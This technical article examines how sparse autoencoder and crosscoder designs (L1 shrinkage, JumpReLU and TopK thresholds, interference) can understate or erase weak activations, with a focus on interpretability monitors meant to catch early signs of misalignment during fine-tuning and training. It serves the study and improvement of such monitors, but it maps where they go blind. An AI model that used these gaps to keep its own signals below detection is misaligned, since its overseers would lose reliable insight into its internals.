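Statisticians know this bias from the Lasso, a regression method that Robert Tibshirani described in 1996. The name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", because the penalty selects a few variables by setting the others to zero and shrinks those that remain. The formula above is the Lasso solution for a single variable. It is only approximate when several latents overlap, because the solution then also depends on which others are active. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe an L1 SAE as an encoder that learns to predict the Lasso solution in one step.

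Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, give the reading as g − cd/2, where c is their L1 coefficient and d is the number of entries in an activation. This is the same result with λ = cd, because they divide the squared error by d. Their loss function is (g − a)²/d + ca, and multiplying it by d gives (g − a)² + cda. In their experiments on Pythia-70m, a small open model, c was 0.002 and d was 512, so the predicted shrinkage is 0.512. Anyone who reuses a published coefficient should check whether the error was divided by d. If it was, the same c would subtract about 4.1 in a model whose activations have 4,096 entries.

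### Which comparisons the offset distorts

A lower cutoff can make up for a constant offset, except where the reading is already zero, but some comparisons between readings will still be wrong. Ratios are wrong even above zero. With an offset of 0.2, a strength that doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 appears to quadruple, from 0.1 to 0.4. Differences are wrong when one of the values is below the offset. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 appears as a rise from 0 to 0.1, half its true size. A ranking of latents by how much they rose during fine-tuning, like the one that led to the persona latent, would therefore place a latent that started below the offset too low if the latents came from an L1 SAE.

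Comparing different latents is riskier, because the offset varies between them in practice. Wright and Sharkey removed the penalty from trained SAEs, let the strengths readjust, and measured how much each latent's average strength rose. The rise had almost no correlation with the latent's original strength (−0.08), as the formula predicts. But it had a correlation of 0.57 with how often the latent was active, which the formula does not predict. The penalty seems to reduce the strength of frequently active latents more.

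Rare latents may have a different problem, which Wright and Sharkey call regression dilution. The rarer a concept is, the larger the share of its latent's activity that comes from accidental overlap with other concepts. That noise makes the SAE learn too low a strength, even without a penalty. Wright and Sharkey consider this explanation likely but did not test it directly. If they are right, the activations of a latent for rare harmful behaviour would still be too weak after correcting for the penalty.

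Measuring shrinkage across a whole SAE gives little information about weak signals. Wright and Sharkey compared the length of the reconstruction with the length of the original activation, and found that the reconstruction averaged less than 90% of the original length in every layer but the last. Some of that gap would exist without any shrinkage. If an unbiased SAE fails to explain 19% of an activation's squared length, its reconstruction has 81% of the squared length, or 90% of the length.

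Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure they call γ, the number by which every reconstruction should be divided to minimize the error. It is 1 when there is no overall shrinkage. For ordinary L1 SAEs, γ was below 1 and fell further as the penalty grew. But γ mostly reflects strong signals. If the three strengths in the example above are equally common, γ is (0.8² + 0.1²) / (0.8 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.3), or 0.78. That corresponds to a loss of about a fifth, although the middle signal lost two thirds of its strength. The signal that reads as zero adds nothing to either sum, so leaving it out would not change γ.

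### The refitting test

A more direct test checks whether different strengths would have rebuilt the activations better:

1. Run the SAE on activations it was not trained on, and record which latents are active on each token.
2. Freeze that list and the latents' directions.
3. Adjust only the strengths of the active latents, without letting any go below zero, until the reconstruction error is as small as possible.
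4. Compare the new strengths and the new error with the originals.

If the penalty has caused shrinkage, most strengths will rise. In the one-latent example, 0.8 rises to 1.0 and the error disappears. If strengths rise and fall about equally, the test detects no systematic shrinkage, although individual strengths may still be inaccurate.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought this test to the study of language models from older methods such as the relaxed Lasso, which drops or weakens the penalty once the Lasso has chosen its variables. Refitting tended to raise the feature strengths in their L1 autoencoders but not in their TopK ones, which have no penalty on strength. It reduced the reconstruction error of both but closed only part of the gap between them, so the L1 autoencoders must have had other faults besides shrinkage.

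In July 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* repeated the test on a small artificial network that has eight dimensions for 32 known concepts. The network represents 22 of the concepts well and drops the other ten. The paper compared an L1 SAE with a TopK SAE on 5,000 new activations. Each SAE had 128 latents, with about four active at a time.

| SAE | Fall in reconstruction error after refitting | Average change in strength |
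|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The TopK strengths must have changed, because the error fell by nearly two thirds, but the increases and decreases cancelled out. The L1 strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average. Refitting removed so much of the L1 SAE's error that it would have ended up well below that of the original TopK SAE, a better result than Gao and colleagues got on real language models. However, the L1 SAE had found directions for only 77% of the 22 concepts, compared with 100% for TopK, and refitting cannot add the missing directions.

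The test also leaves out the signals that matter most for early warning. A latent at zero is not on the frozen list, so refitting leaves it at zero, and the average rise of 22.5% covers only the latents that were still active. Refitting can also add part of a lost signal to the wrong latent. Suppose an active latent has a true strength of 1.0, a lost one has 0.15, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The best fit gives the active latent 1.0 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 1.075, and the extra 0.075 comes from the lost latent, which stays at zero.

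### Low readings without a penalty

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies another cause of low readings, interference between concepts that share dimensions. Its theory leaves out the L1 penalty, so it also applies to TopK SAEs.

In one of their examples, two concepts with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 have opposite directions in the same dimension. The activation contains only the difference, so the SAE's readings are 0.2 and 0. A third concept, with a strength of 0.5, has a dimension to itself and is correctly read as 0.5, so it appears to be the strongest of the three when it is the weakest. Unlike a constant offset, interference can change the order of one latent's readings in this way, because the amount lost depends on what else is active.

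In a more extreme example, all three concepts in the 120-degree arrangement described earlier are active, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Interference and the ReLU reduce these to 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues call this feature vanishing.

Some of that loss is avoidable. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from each of the strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 leaves the activation unchanged. No method could tell those strengths from the resulting 0.4, 0.2 and 0, but either set would rebuild the activation exactly. The SAE misses the 0.2 because its encoder calculates each reading separately. A slower method that solved for all the strengths together could recover it.

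Cui and colleagues show that, in an SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights, readings of this kind minimise the reconstruction error when the directions of overlapping concepts form opposite pairs or polygons. They also show that the SAE recovers every strength exactly if concepts are so rare that two are almost never active together. Real models are somewhere between these two cases, and their directions are unlikely to be so regular. An SAE should measure a weak sign of misalignment most accurately on tokens where few overlapping concepts are active.

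The refitting test would detect neither loss. The reconstruction is already perfect with the opposite pair, and with the three directions the only active latent is already at its best value, 0.3. A TopK SAE can therefore pass the test and still give readings far below the true strengths.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found concepts that always read as zero for a similar reason. In its best TopK SAE, each of the 22 well-represented concepts had a closely matching latent, ignoring sign. For two of them (9%), the latent never activated in 500 samples that contained only that concept. Each of the two shared its latent with a concept in the opposite direction, and the encoder keeps only positive values. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, the paper matched seven of 83 concepts to latents, and one of the seven latents never responded to its concept.

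Steering still worked on such latents, as long as the researcher pushed in the negative direction. A latent can therefore pass a steering test and still fail to activate when its concept is present. Someone choosing latents for a monitor should also run text known to contain the concept and check that the latent responds. If the monitor stores pre-activations, the concept will probably show up there as a large negative number.

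### Repairs

The simplest repair adjusts an SAE after training. Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, gave each latent a scaling factor, and trained those factors and the decoder without the L1 penalty. This reduced the reconstruction error by 9%. It also reversed 24% of the increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) caused by replacing Pythia-70m's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. Training the scaling factors alone achieved 6% and 16%. When they trained the encoder as well, far more latents became active, which defeats the purpose of a sparse autoencoder. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) applies the same repair to SAEs after removing some of their latents.

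The L1 penalty subtracts from a latent's readings, so multiplying them by a scaling factor raises the weak readings less than the strong ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues developed gated SAEs, which correct both. For each latent, a gate value determines whether it is active, and a separate magnitude sets its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate value, before it is converted to on or off, because the on-off step provides no gradient for training. A second reconstruction, made from these gate values, trains the gate to select useful latents. The gate and magnitude calculations share their directions, so a gated SAE is almost as small as an ordinary one, but each training step takes up to 50% more computation.

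In the one-latent example, the gate minimises the same loss as an ordinary L1 SAE, so it turns off whenever the true strength is below 0.2. Above that threshold, the magnitude can take the correct value. The table compares the corrections at λ = 0.4.

| True strength | L1 reading | Reading × 1.25 | Reading + 0.2 if active | Gated SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
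| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of them recovers the weakest signal. A gated SAE removes shrinkage, but it still censors.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that gated SAEs had a γ of about 1 and needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. To find out how much of the improvement came from correcting the strengths, they froze an ordinary L1 SAE and trained only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement. Most of it came from better directions, so the penalty must also have distorted the ordinary SAE's directions. An operator who can retrain an SAE should probably do so instead of correcting the readings of an old one.

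Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, changed the penalty itself. They penalize each latent by its strength raised to a power p, which starts at 1, the ordinary L1 penalty, and falls to 0.2 during training. As p approaches zero, the penalty becomes the same for every active latent. On models that play chess and Othello, this method performed about as well as gated SAEs with less computation. By the end of training, it pushes strong latents down less than L1 does, but pushes the weakest ones down more. With the same coefficient, the push at p = 0.2 is a fifth as large as L1's for a latent of strength 1.0 and about 26% larger for one of strength 0.1.

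Chaudhry and colleagues' correction would probably be worse for weak signals. They want to prevent dead latents, which never become active. Their SAE gives each latent its own L1 penalty, which is smaller the more active the latent has been on average. This nearly eliminates the offset for common, strong latents. But a latent for harmful behaviour would have very little activity in ordinary text. In the simplest version of their formula, a latent with a hundredth of the reference activity gets a hundred times the penalty, up to a cap. They also add a penalty on squared strength, which shrinks the remaining readings by a constant proportion.

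To reduce interference, Cui and colleagues weight the reconstruction error so that dimensions shared by many concepts count for less. On synthetic data, an SAE trained this way recovered the concepts' true strengths better than an ordinary one when many concepts were active at once. On Pythia-160M, where the true strengths are unknown, they measured how well a language model could predict which texts activate a latent from a description of it. The score rose by 3.8 percentage points on average. This is evidence that the latents are clearer, but not that weak readings are more accurate. The method could make readings less accurate for a faint concept that lies mostly in the dimensions given less weight.

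Removing the L1 penalty, as TopK and JumpReLU SAEs do, has a drawback too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that adding an L1 penalty back to a TopK SAE made the latents more similar between training runs with different random seeds. TopK limits the number of active latents but not their strengths, so it can represent the main axis of variation in the activations with one latent or with several that point partly along it. The L1 penalty is smaller for the single latent, because the several latents need a larger total strength to represent the same variation. Some shrinkage may therefore be acceptable to an operator who wants to follow the same latent across retrained SAEs.

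### Crosscoders and concepts that seem new

Shrinkage can produce a more serious error when researchers compare two models. A crosscoder is an SAE trained jointly on the activations of two models, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. Each latent has one strength on a given token, shared by both models, but a separate direction for each model. If a latent's direction has zero length in the base model, the latent contributes nothing there, which suggests that fine-tuning introduced the concept. Researchers call such latents chat-only.

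Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that an L1 penalty makes this conclusion unreliable. The penalty on a latent is its strength times the sum of the two lengths, so it penalizes the length in each model. If the concept always has the same strength when it is present, the calculation for a single latent applies to each model separately. With λ = 0.4, a concept at 0.3 in the chat model is measured as 0.1, and the same concept at 0.15 in the base model is measured as 0. The concept then appears to be entirely new in the chat model, even though the base model already had it at half strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

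They also describe a related error, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a chat-only latent and one or more base latents. In the simplest case, it learns two latents with the same direction, one for each model. The L1 penalty does not discourage this, because it is exactly the same for two separate latents as for one shared latent.

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to find such errors. For a latent that appears to be chat-only, they find the multiple, β, of its contribution to the chat model that best fits the base model's activations across many tokens. They then find β for the chat model's activations in the same way, and divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

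In the example above, the latent's contribution is 0.1, so β is 1.5 for the base model and 3 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.5, which is correct. The shrinkage cancels out because both values of β scale the same shrunken contribution.

If the base model's direction shrank to zero, the missing concept is in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. If other latents represent the concept instead, it is in the reconstruction. To tell these two causes of error apart, Minder and colleagues calculate one ratio for the unreconstructed part and another for the reconstruction.

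They trained an L1 crosscoder on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and 3,176 of its latents looked chat-only. They counted a latent as really chat-specific if its ratio was below 0.2 in the unreconstructed part and below 0.5 in the reconstruction. Most did not meet both thresholds. Some had ratios of about 0.5 in the unreconstructed part, a sign of substantial complete shrinkage, and many were as visible in the base model's reconstruction as latents classified as shared.

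To correct the shrinkage, the L1 penalty was replaced with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of text. A latent that is kept can have a short direction in the base model without being pushed towards zero. Splitting a concept into two latents uses up two of the kept places, so BatchTopK also discourages splitting, which the L1 penalty did not. Most of the chat-only latents in the new crosscoder passed the test, including latents for refusals, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

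Minder and colleagues then tested which latents affect the model's answers. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting next-token probabilities were to the unmodified chat model's. For each crosscoder, they took the 3,176 latents that looked most specific to the chat model and split them in half, again by the lengths of their directions.

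In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more specific half of the latents closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of the answer, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the more specific half did no better than the other. When the L1 latents were ranked by latent scaling instead of by length, the top half did almost as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured the difference between the models, but ranking by length selected the wrong latents.

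These results come mainly from the middle layers of small models, though Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 models. Even the BatchTopK crosscoder failed to reconstruct part of the activations, and over full answers that part carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the crosscoder's latents did. The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that now responds to different text.

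### How a gradual rise could look sudden

Researchers can also train a crosscoder on several checkpoints from one run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this for pretraining and uses the relative lengths of a latent's directions to judge whether a concept belongs to one checkpoint or several. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes the same approach for models that learn a series of tasks, with a penalty that pushes the length of a latent's direction towards zero in models where the latent is inactive or not shared.

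If that penalty works like the L1 penalty above, a faint precursor of misalignment could be present in an early checkpoint but be measured as zero. This is an inference from the algebra and from Minder and colleagues' comparison of finished models, and they did not test it on a series of checkpoints. Suppose a harmful concept grows steadily over six checkpoints, from 0.05 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05. With λ = 0.4, the readings would be 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.10. The concept would seem to appear at the fifth checkpoint, four checkpoints late. Anyone comparing that checkpoint with the start of misbehaviour might conclude that there had been no early sign.

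A concept that arrived suddenly could leave the same record. Researchers could use latent scaling to distinguish sudden arrival from gradual growth. They would take the latent's contribution at a late checkpoint, where it is strong, and fit a multiple of it to the activations at each earlier checkpoint. A steady rise in the fitted multiple would suggest gradual growth. They would need to repeat the fits in a matched harmless run, because overlapping concepts can make the multiple positive even when the harmful concept is absent.

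*Learning to Read Out* (2026), which uses a crosscoder to track how the weights that produce a model's logits change during pretraining, leaves the lengths unconstrained. It warns that only the shape of a latent's curve over time has meaning, because rescaling the latent changes the height of the whole curve without changing the fit. A single length cutoff for all latents would therefore make little sense in such a crosscoder. It would be better to compare each latent with its own history.

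Weak early signals are much easier to find in a finished training run than in one still in progress. A BatchTopK crosscoder can preserve a weak early signal in a finished run because the concept's strength in later checkpoints gets its latent selected. During training, those checkpoints don't exist yet, and if the concept is weak in every checkpoint so far, its latent may never be among the strongest, or the crosscoder may not learn one.

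Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a similar difficulty in synthetic data, where crosscoders learned concepts specific to one model later than shared ones. They reduced the delay by reserving some latents for each model and fixing their length at zero in the other. This found more of the specific concepts but also produced more false positives, including some shared concepts. They consider this tradeoff worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than flagging too many. However, the method is poorly suited to finding out when a concept first appeared, because reporting a shared concept as specific to the later model would hide an early sign.

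## Setting activation thresholds in JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders

Without an L1 penalty, an SAE no longer underestimates the values of the latents it keeps, but it still has to set most latents to zero. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any latent whose value is below a fixed threshold, while a TopK or BatchTopK SAE zeroes a latent if enough others are stronger. Neither rule changes the values that remain, so anyone using the SAE for monitoring mainly needs to know which weak values it removes.

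### The best threshold for one latent

A JumpReLU SAE leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it is above the latent's threshold, θ, and otherwise sets it to zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained these SAEs with an L0 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each active latent.

The single latent from the L1 example, with a concept at strength g, shows where the best threshold lies. If the SAE keeps the latent, the reconstruction is exact and the only cost is λ. If the SAE drops it, there is no penalty but the squared error is g². Keeping the latent is therefore cheaper when g² is greater than λ, which gives the threshold:

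θ = √λ

With λ = 0.04, the threshold is 0.2. The L1 SAE in the earlier example reached zero at the same strength with λ = 0.4. The two values are not comparable, because λ here is a penalty per active latent, while in the L1 SAE it is a penalty per unit of strength.

| True strength | Cost of keeping | Cost of dropping | JumpReLU reading | L1 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
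| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0 |

JumpReLU removes the shrinkage but still sets activations below the threshold to zero. The threshold scales with the square root of λ, so keeping the signal at 0.15 would require λ below 0.0225, and the weaker sparsity penalty would apply to every other latent too.

These readings match those of the gated SAE because a gated SAE whose two calculations share their directions computes the same function as a JumpReLU SAE, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed in their earlier paper. The two differ only in how they are trained.

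The rule θ = √λ is an idealisation that assumes no other concept affects the reading, the encoder measures g exactly and training finds the best threshold. It also depends on the scale of the activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescaled these to an average squared length of 1, so a λ of 0.04 means that a concept must account for 4% of a typical activation's squared length to be worth keeping. Lieberum and colleagues also trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on rescaled activations, but converted the finished SAEs back to the model's own units. Comparing those thresholds with √λ requires undoing the conversion.

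### How training finds the threshold

Networks learn by following the slope of the loss, and a step function has no useful slope. If a token's pre-activation is 0.5, moving the threshold θ from 0.200 to 0.201 changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents. The loss for that token stays the same, so its gradient doesn't show whether to raise or lower θ.

The average loss over many tokens does change, because a few pre-activations lie between 0.200 and 0.201 and no longer activate the latent. For the single latent above, the slope of the average loss is (θ² − λ) times the density of pre-activations at θ. If θ is 0.1, an activation at the threshold reduces the error by 0.01 but adds a penalty of 0.04, so training should raise θ. If θ is 0.3, it reduces the error by 0.09 for the same penalty, so training should lower θ. The error reduction equals the penalty when θ is 0.2.

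Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope from the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. They use a straight-through estimator, which computes the SAE's output with the real step and the update with an artificial slope. They set the width of the window, called the bandwidth, to 0.001, and a 2026 paper by He and colleagues used the same value. According to Lieberum and colleagues, too wide a window gives steady but biased estimates, which leave the SAE sparse but less accurate than it could be. Too narrow a window gives estimates so noisy that the thresholds fail to train, and the SAE is not sparse.

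The L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds. The rest of the SAE learns only to reconstruct activations, so the feature strengths do not shrink.

A narrow window leaves little evidence about rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a million, with strengths spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3. A window 0.001 wide covers 1/200 of that range. Of the 8 billion tokens that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used for training, only about 40 would contain the concept and fall inside the window. Most of the other tokens in the window would be there because of interference, so interference would largely determine the threshold.

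### Why a latent needs a threshold at all

A latent's direction overlaps with those of other concepts, so these concepts can push its reading up or down even when its own concept is absent. A monitor therefore can't treat every positive value as a sign of the concept. The readings with the concept present ("on") and absent ("off") form two overlapping distributions, and a lower threshold lets in more false activity.

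In their gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the effect of a threshold with a made-up latent. Its readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when it is off, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is on. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the share of off readings that get through from half to 16%, and still keeps 98% of the on readings.

An ordinary ReLU can't use that threshold without distorting the strengths, because it outputs only the amount by which each strength exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 1, a ReLU outputs 1 for a latent whose true strength is 2, while JumpReLU outputs 2. An L1 penalty causes a similar underestimate.

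Interference also raises the best threshold. Suppose a latent reads exactly θ, and q is the probability that its concept is really present at that strength. If the concept is present, keeping the latent removes θ² of squared error. If the reading comes from other concepts that the SAE has already reconstructed, keeping it adds θ². On average, it pays to keep the latent only if:

(2q − 1)θ² > λ

With no interference, q is 1 and the rule is the same as before. If q is 0.75, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.28. If q is 0.5 or less, keeping the latent increases the average loss even if λ is zero.

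This is bad for rare concepts, because the rarer a concept is, the more likely a given reading is to be false. The made-up latent is on half the time, which is much too often for a real one, according to the paper that introduced it. With λ at zero, the best threshold for it is about 1.2, which misses 5% of the on readings. If the concept were present on 10% of tokens, the best threshold would be about 1.8, which misses a third of them. At 1%, no reading would be more likely true than false, so it would be best to leave the latent off entirely.

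The example shows that the best threshold for reconstruction can be a poor one for detecting rare harm. Training treats missed and false signals as the same kind of error, but an operator may care far more about one of them. Real concepts may stand out from the interference much more clearly than the one in this example, and an SAE can also learn a better direction.

### Losing a place to stronger latents

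A TopK SAE keeps the K largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the threshold a latent must exceed varies with the other latents' pre-activations. Suppose K is 3 and a latent for malicious characters has a pre-activation of 0.4. The SAE keeps it if the other pre-activations on that token are 6.0, 2.5 and 0.3, but sets it to zero if they are 6.0, 2.5 and 0.9.

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k strongest latents for each input, so a latent can disappear from its output without weakening. For example, if fine-tuning on a new writing style strengthens a harmless latent from 0.3 to 0.9, that latent can push a malicious one out of the top k. If the style latent later weakens, the malicious latent can reappear. A monitor that reads only the autoencoder's output can't distinguish either event from a real change in the malicious latent's strength.

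Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, point out that a fixed K also cannot adjust to concepts that need different numbers of latents. Some need only one, while others occupy several dimensions and need many. In their synthetic data, TopK reconstructed concepts with more than K dimensions badly. JumpReLU adapted somewhat better, but each of its latents turns on along a flat boundary in activation space, so if a concept's boundary is curved, no choice of θ will separate it from the others.

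BatchTopK, described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the largest n × K values across a batch of n tokens, instead of K values on each token. Suppose K is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with strengths 6.0, 2.5 and 1.2 and the other with 0.9 and 0.3. TopK keeps the largest two on each token. BatchTopK keeps 6.0, 2.5, 1.2 and 0.9, and drops the 0.3 because the 1.2 on the other token is larger. In practice, the number of active latents varied from one to more than 80 per token. Many of the tokens with the fewest active latents were the marker that begins a text, which carries little information.

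*Priors in Time* (2025) treats TopK as an L0 penalty whose strength is set separately for each token, and BatchTopK as one whose strength is the same across a batch. JumpReLU's penalty has the same strength everywhere. On a token with many strong concepts, TopK's penalty is high, so TopK is more likely to drop a weak concept.

A monitor that applied BatchTopK directly would give a text different readings depending on the other texts in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues avoid this by switching to a fixed threshold after training. They estimate it by averaging the smallest values kept in each of many batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also replaces the selection with a threshold estimated from training. The result is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all latents, which may be too strict for a latent with little interference and too loose for a noisy one.

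### What noise does to the selection

In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) added random noise to the latents' values during training, before the SAE selected which latents to keep. They wanted to test whether noise would make SAEs learn more general concepts. It didn't, but their results show that the selection rules fail in different ways.

The experiment used a one-layer language model and SAEs with 2,048 latents, aiming for 256 active on each token. Each stability test ran the same token through a trained SAE twice with different noise, then divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in at least one. Two random selections of 256 latents would score about 0.067 on average.

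| Noise (standard deviation) | Active latents, JumpReLU | Overlap, JumpReLU | Overlap, TopK | Overlap, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 122 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.37 | 203 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.22 | 331 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.14 | 268 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.08 | 269 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 270 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

With the most noise, the number of active latents in the JumpReLU SAE fell to 122, less than half the target of 256. Baker and Li explain that the noise pushed values below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At a noise level of 0.22, the number overshot to 331. Without noise it was about 270, slightly above the target, probably because their penalty grows with the squared distance from the target, so a small overshoot adds almost nothing to the penalty while the extra latents still reduce the error.

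TopK and BatchTopK held the number of active latents at the target, but at high noise they selected latents almost at random. In a TopK SAE trained without noise, the typical gap between the smallest value kept and the largest one dropped was 0.0001, hundreds of times smaller than the weakest noise in the experiment.

This setting exaggerates the problem. One latent in eight was active, compared with about one in 800 in some recent SAEs, which put many more values close to the threshold. The noise was also artificial, and an SAE trained without it might respond differently. Still, with JumpReLU, an operator can easily monitor the number of active latents, and a sudden change is a sign that the readings may have become unreliable. With TopK, that number is fixed, so the operator has to check which latents are active.

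### Averaging before thresholding

A threshold makes sense for a single token, where a small value is probably noise. Over many tokens, the noise partly cancels out, so a small shift can become obvious if the threshold hasn't already removed the small values.

Suppose a latent's pre-activation on harmless text is noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and early misalignment adds 0.2 to it on every token. A monitor averages the pre-activation over 400 tokens, and the noise is independent across tokens. The average has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05, so the shift is 0.2/0.05 = 4 standard errors, which is easy to detect.

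Now suppose the SAE has a threshold of 3 and the monitor counts the tokens above it. In harmless text, each token has a 0.135% chance of exceeding 3, so the expected count is about 0.5. With the shift, the chance is 0.256% and the expected count is about 1.0. A rule that flags texts with three or more such tokens would flag about 2% of harmless texts and 8% of shifted ones. A rule based on the plain average, with the same rate of false alarms, would catch 97% of shifted texts.

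| Threshold | Expected count, harmless | Expected count, shifted | Shift in standard errors | Tokens needed for a shift of 4 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | – | – | 4.0 | 400 |
| 1 | 63 | 85 | 2.9 | about 750 |
| 2 | 9 | 14 | 1.8 | about 2,000 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | about 15,000 |

A high threshold therefore leaves some evidence, but collecting it takes far more tokens. Averaging the thresholded strengths instead of counting tokens hardly helps, because the shift is still only 0.7 standard errors.

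The comparison reverses for a signal concentrated in a few tokens. If misalignment adds 5 to each of three tokens and nothing to the other 397, the average rises by 0.75 standard errors. The rule based on the average would catch 9% of these texts, while the rule that counts tokens above 3 would catch 96%.

Averaging helps less when the noise is correlated across tokens, as it is within one text, where tokens share a topic and a style. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.01, the standard error of the average rises from 0.05 to 0.11, and the shift falls from 4 standard errors to 1.8. Adding more tokens from the same text wouldn't help much, because averaging doesn't remove the noise they share, and the shift could never exceed 2 standard errors.

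The count above 3 is much less affected, with its shift staying at about 0.6 standard errors, because weakly correlated tokens are rarely extreme at the same time. Averaging is still better, but by a factor of about three instead of six. So an operator should average over many unrelated prompts and estimate the standard error from the variation between prompts, not between tokens.

Averaging removes only random noise, so the operator still needs a matched harmless run to rule out harmless effects of fine-tuning.

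### What a builder can choose

The first choice is how many latents to keep active per input, on average (the L0). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that keeping very few damages the latents themselves, even though a short list is easier to read. They trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. The SAE learned the right directions with an L0 of 11, but with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of other concepts that tended to occur, or not to occur, alongside its own.

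Mixing the directions reduces the error that training minimizes. With only five latents allowed, the correct directions gave a squared error of 4.88, while the mixed ones gave 2.73. A latent meant for harmful medical advice could therefore absorb part of a general medical concept and respond to harmless medical text. Lowering the threshold afterwards would bring back weak values, but along the wrong direction.

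Keeping too many latents active also mixed concepts, but many latents remained correct. An SAE that began training with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the right directions, while one that began at 2 never fully recovered. Starting with too many active latents is therefore safer than starting with too few when the SAE will be used to monitor weak signals.

Nobody knows the true L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest comparing SAEs with different L0 values and choosing the L0 at which pairs of latent directions have the lowest average absolute cosine similarity. Mixed latents share components, which makes their directions more similar. On Gemma 2 2B, this choice agreed with the L0 at which small sets of latents were best at classifying text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs keep too few latents.

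He and colleagues found that increasing the number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed how well their SAEs reconstructed activations. But when they put the reconstructions back into the model, the SAEs with 160 active latents generally preserved its predictions better. Someone who trains an SAE and looks only at reconstruction error could easily choose an L0 that is too low. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope with SAEs at several sparsity levels for each part of the model, so users can compare levels without training new SAEs.

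Builders can also change the rule after training, within limits. When Gao and colleagues kept more latents in TopK SAEs than they had during training, reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became substantially worse, because the SAE had never learned to use the additional values together. Adding a second loss term during training, computed with four times as many latents, fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at the original K. A builder who expects to lower the threshold later should plan for it during training.

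JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, balancing reconstruction error against the number of active latents. A monitor can use different thresholds. For a short list of latents that matter for safety, the builder can leave the SAE unchanged, read the pre-activations, and set each latent's cutoff based on its values on harmless text.

That requires storing the pre-activations. Saving all of them is wasteful, since an SAE with 65,000 latents produces about 16 times as many numbers per token as an activation with 4,096 entries. Saving the activation itself, or only the pre-activations of the latents on the list, takes less space. The builder should also check how the software defines "pre-activations". For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses the term for values that have already passed through a ReLU, which turns every negative value into zero.

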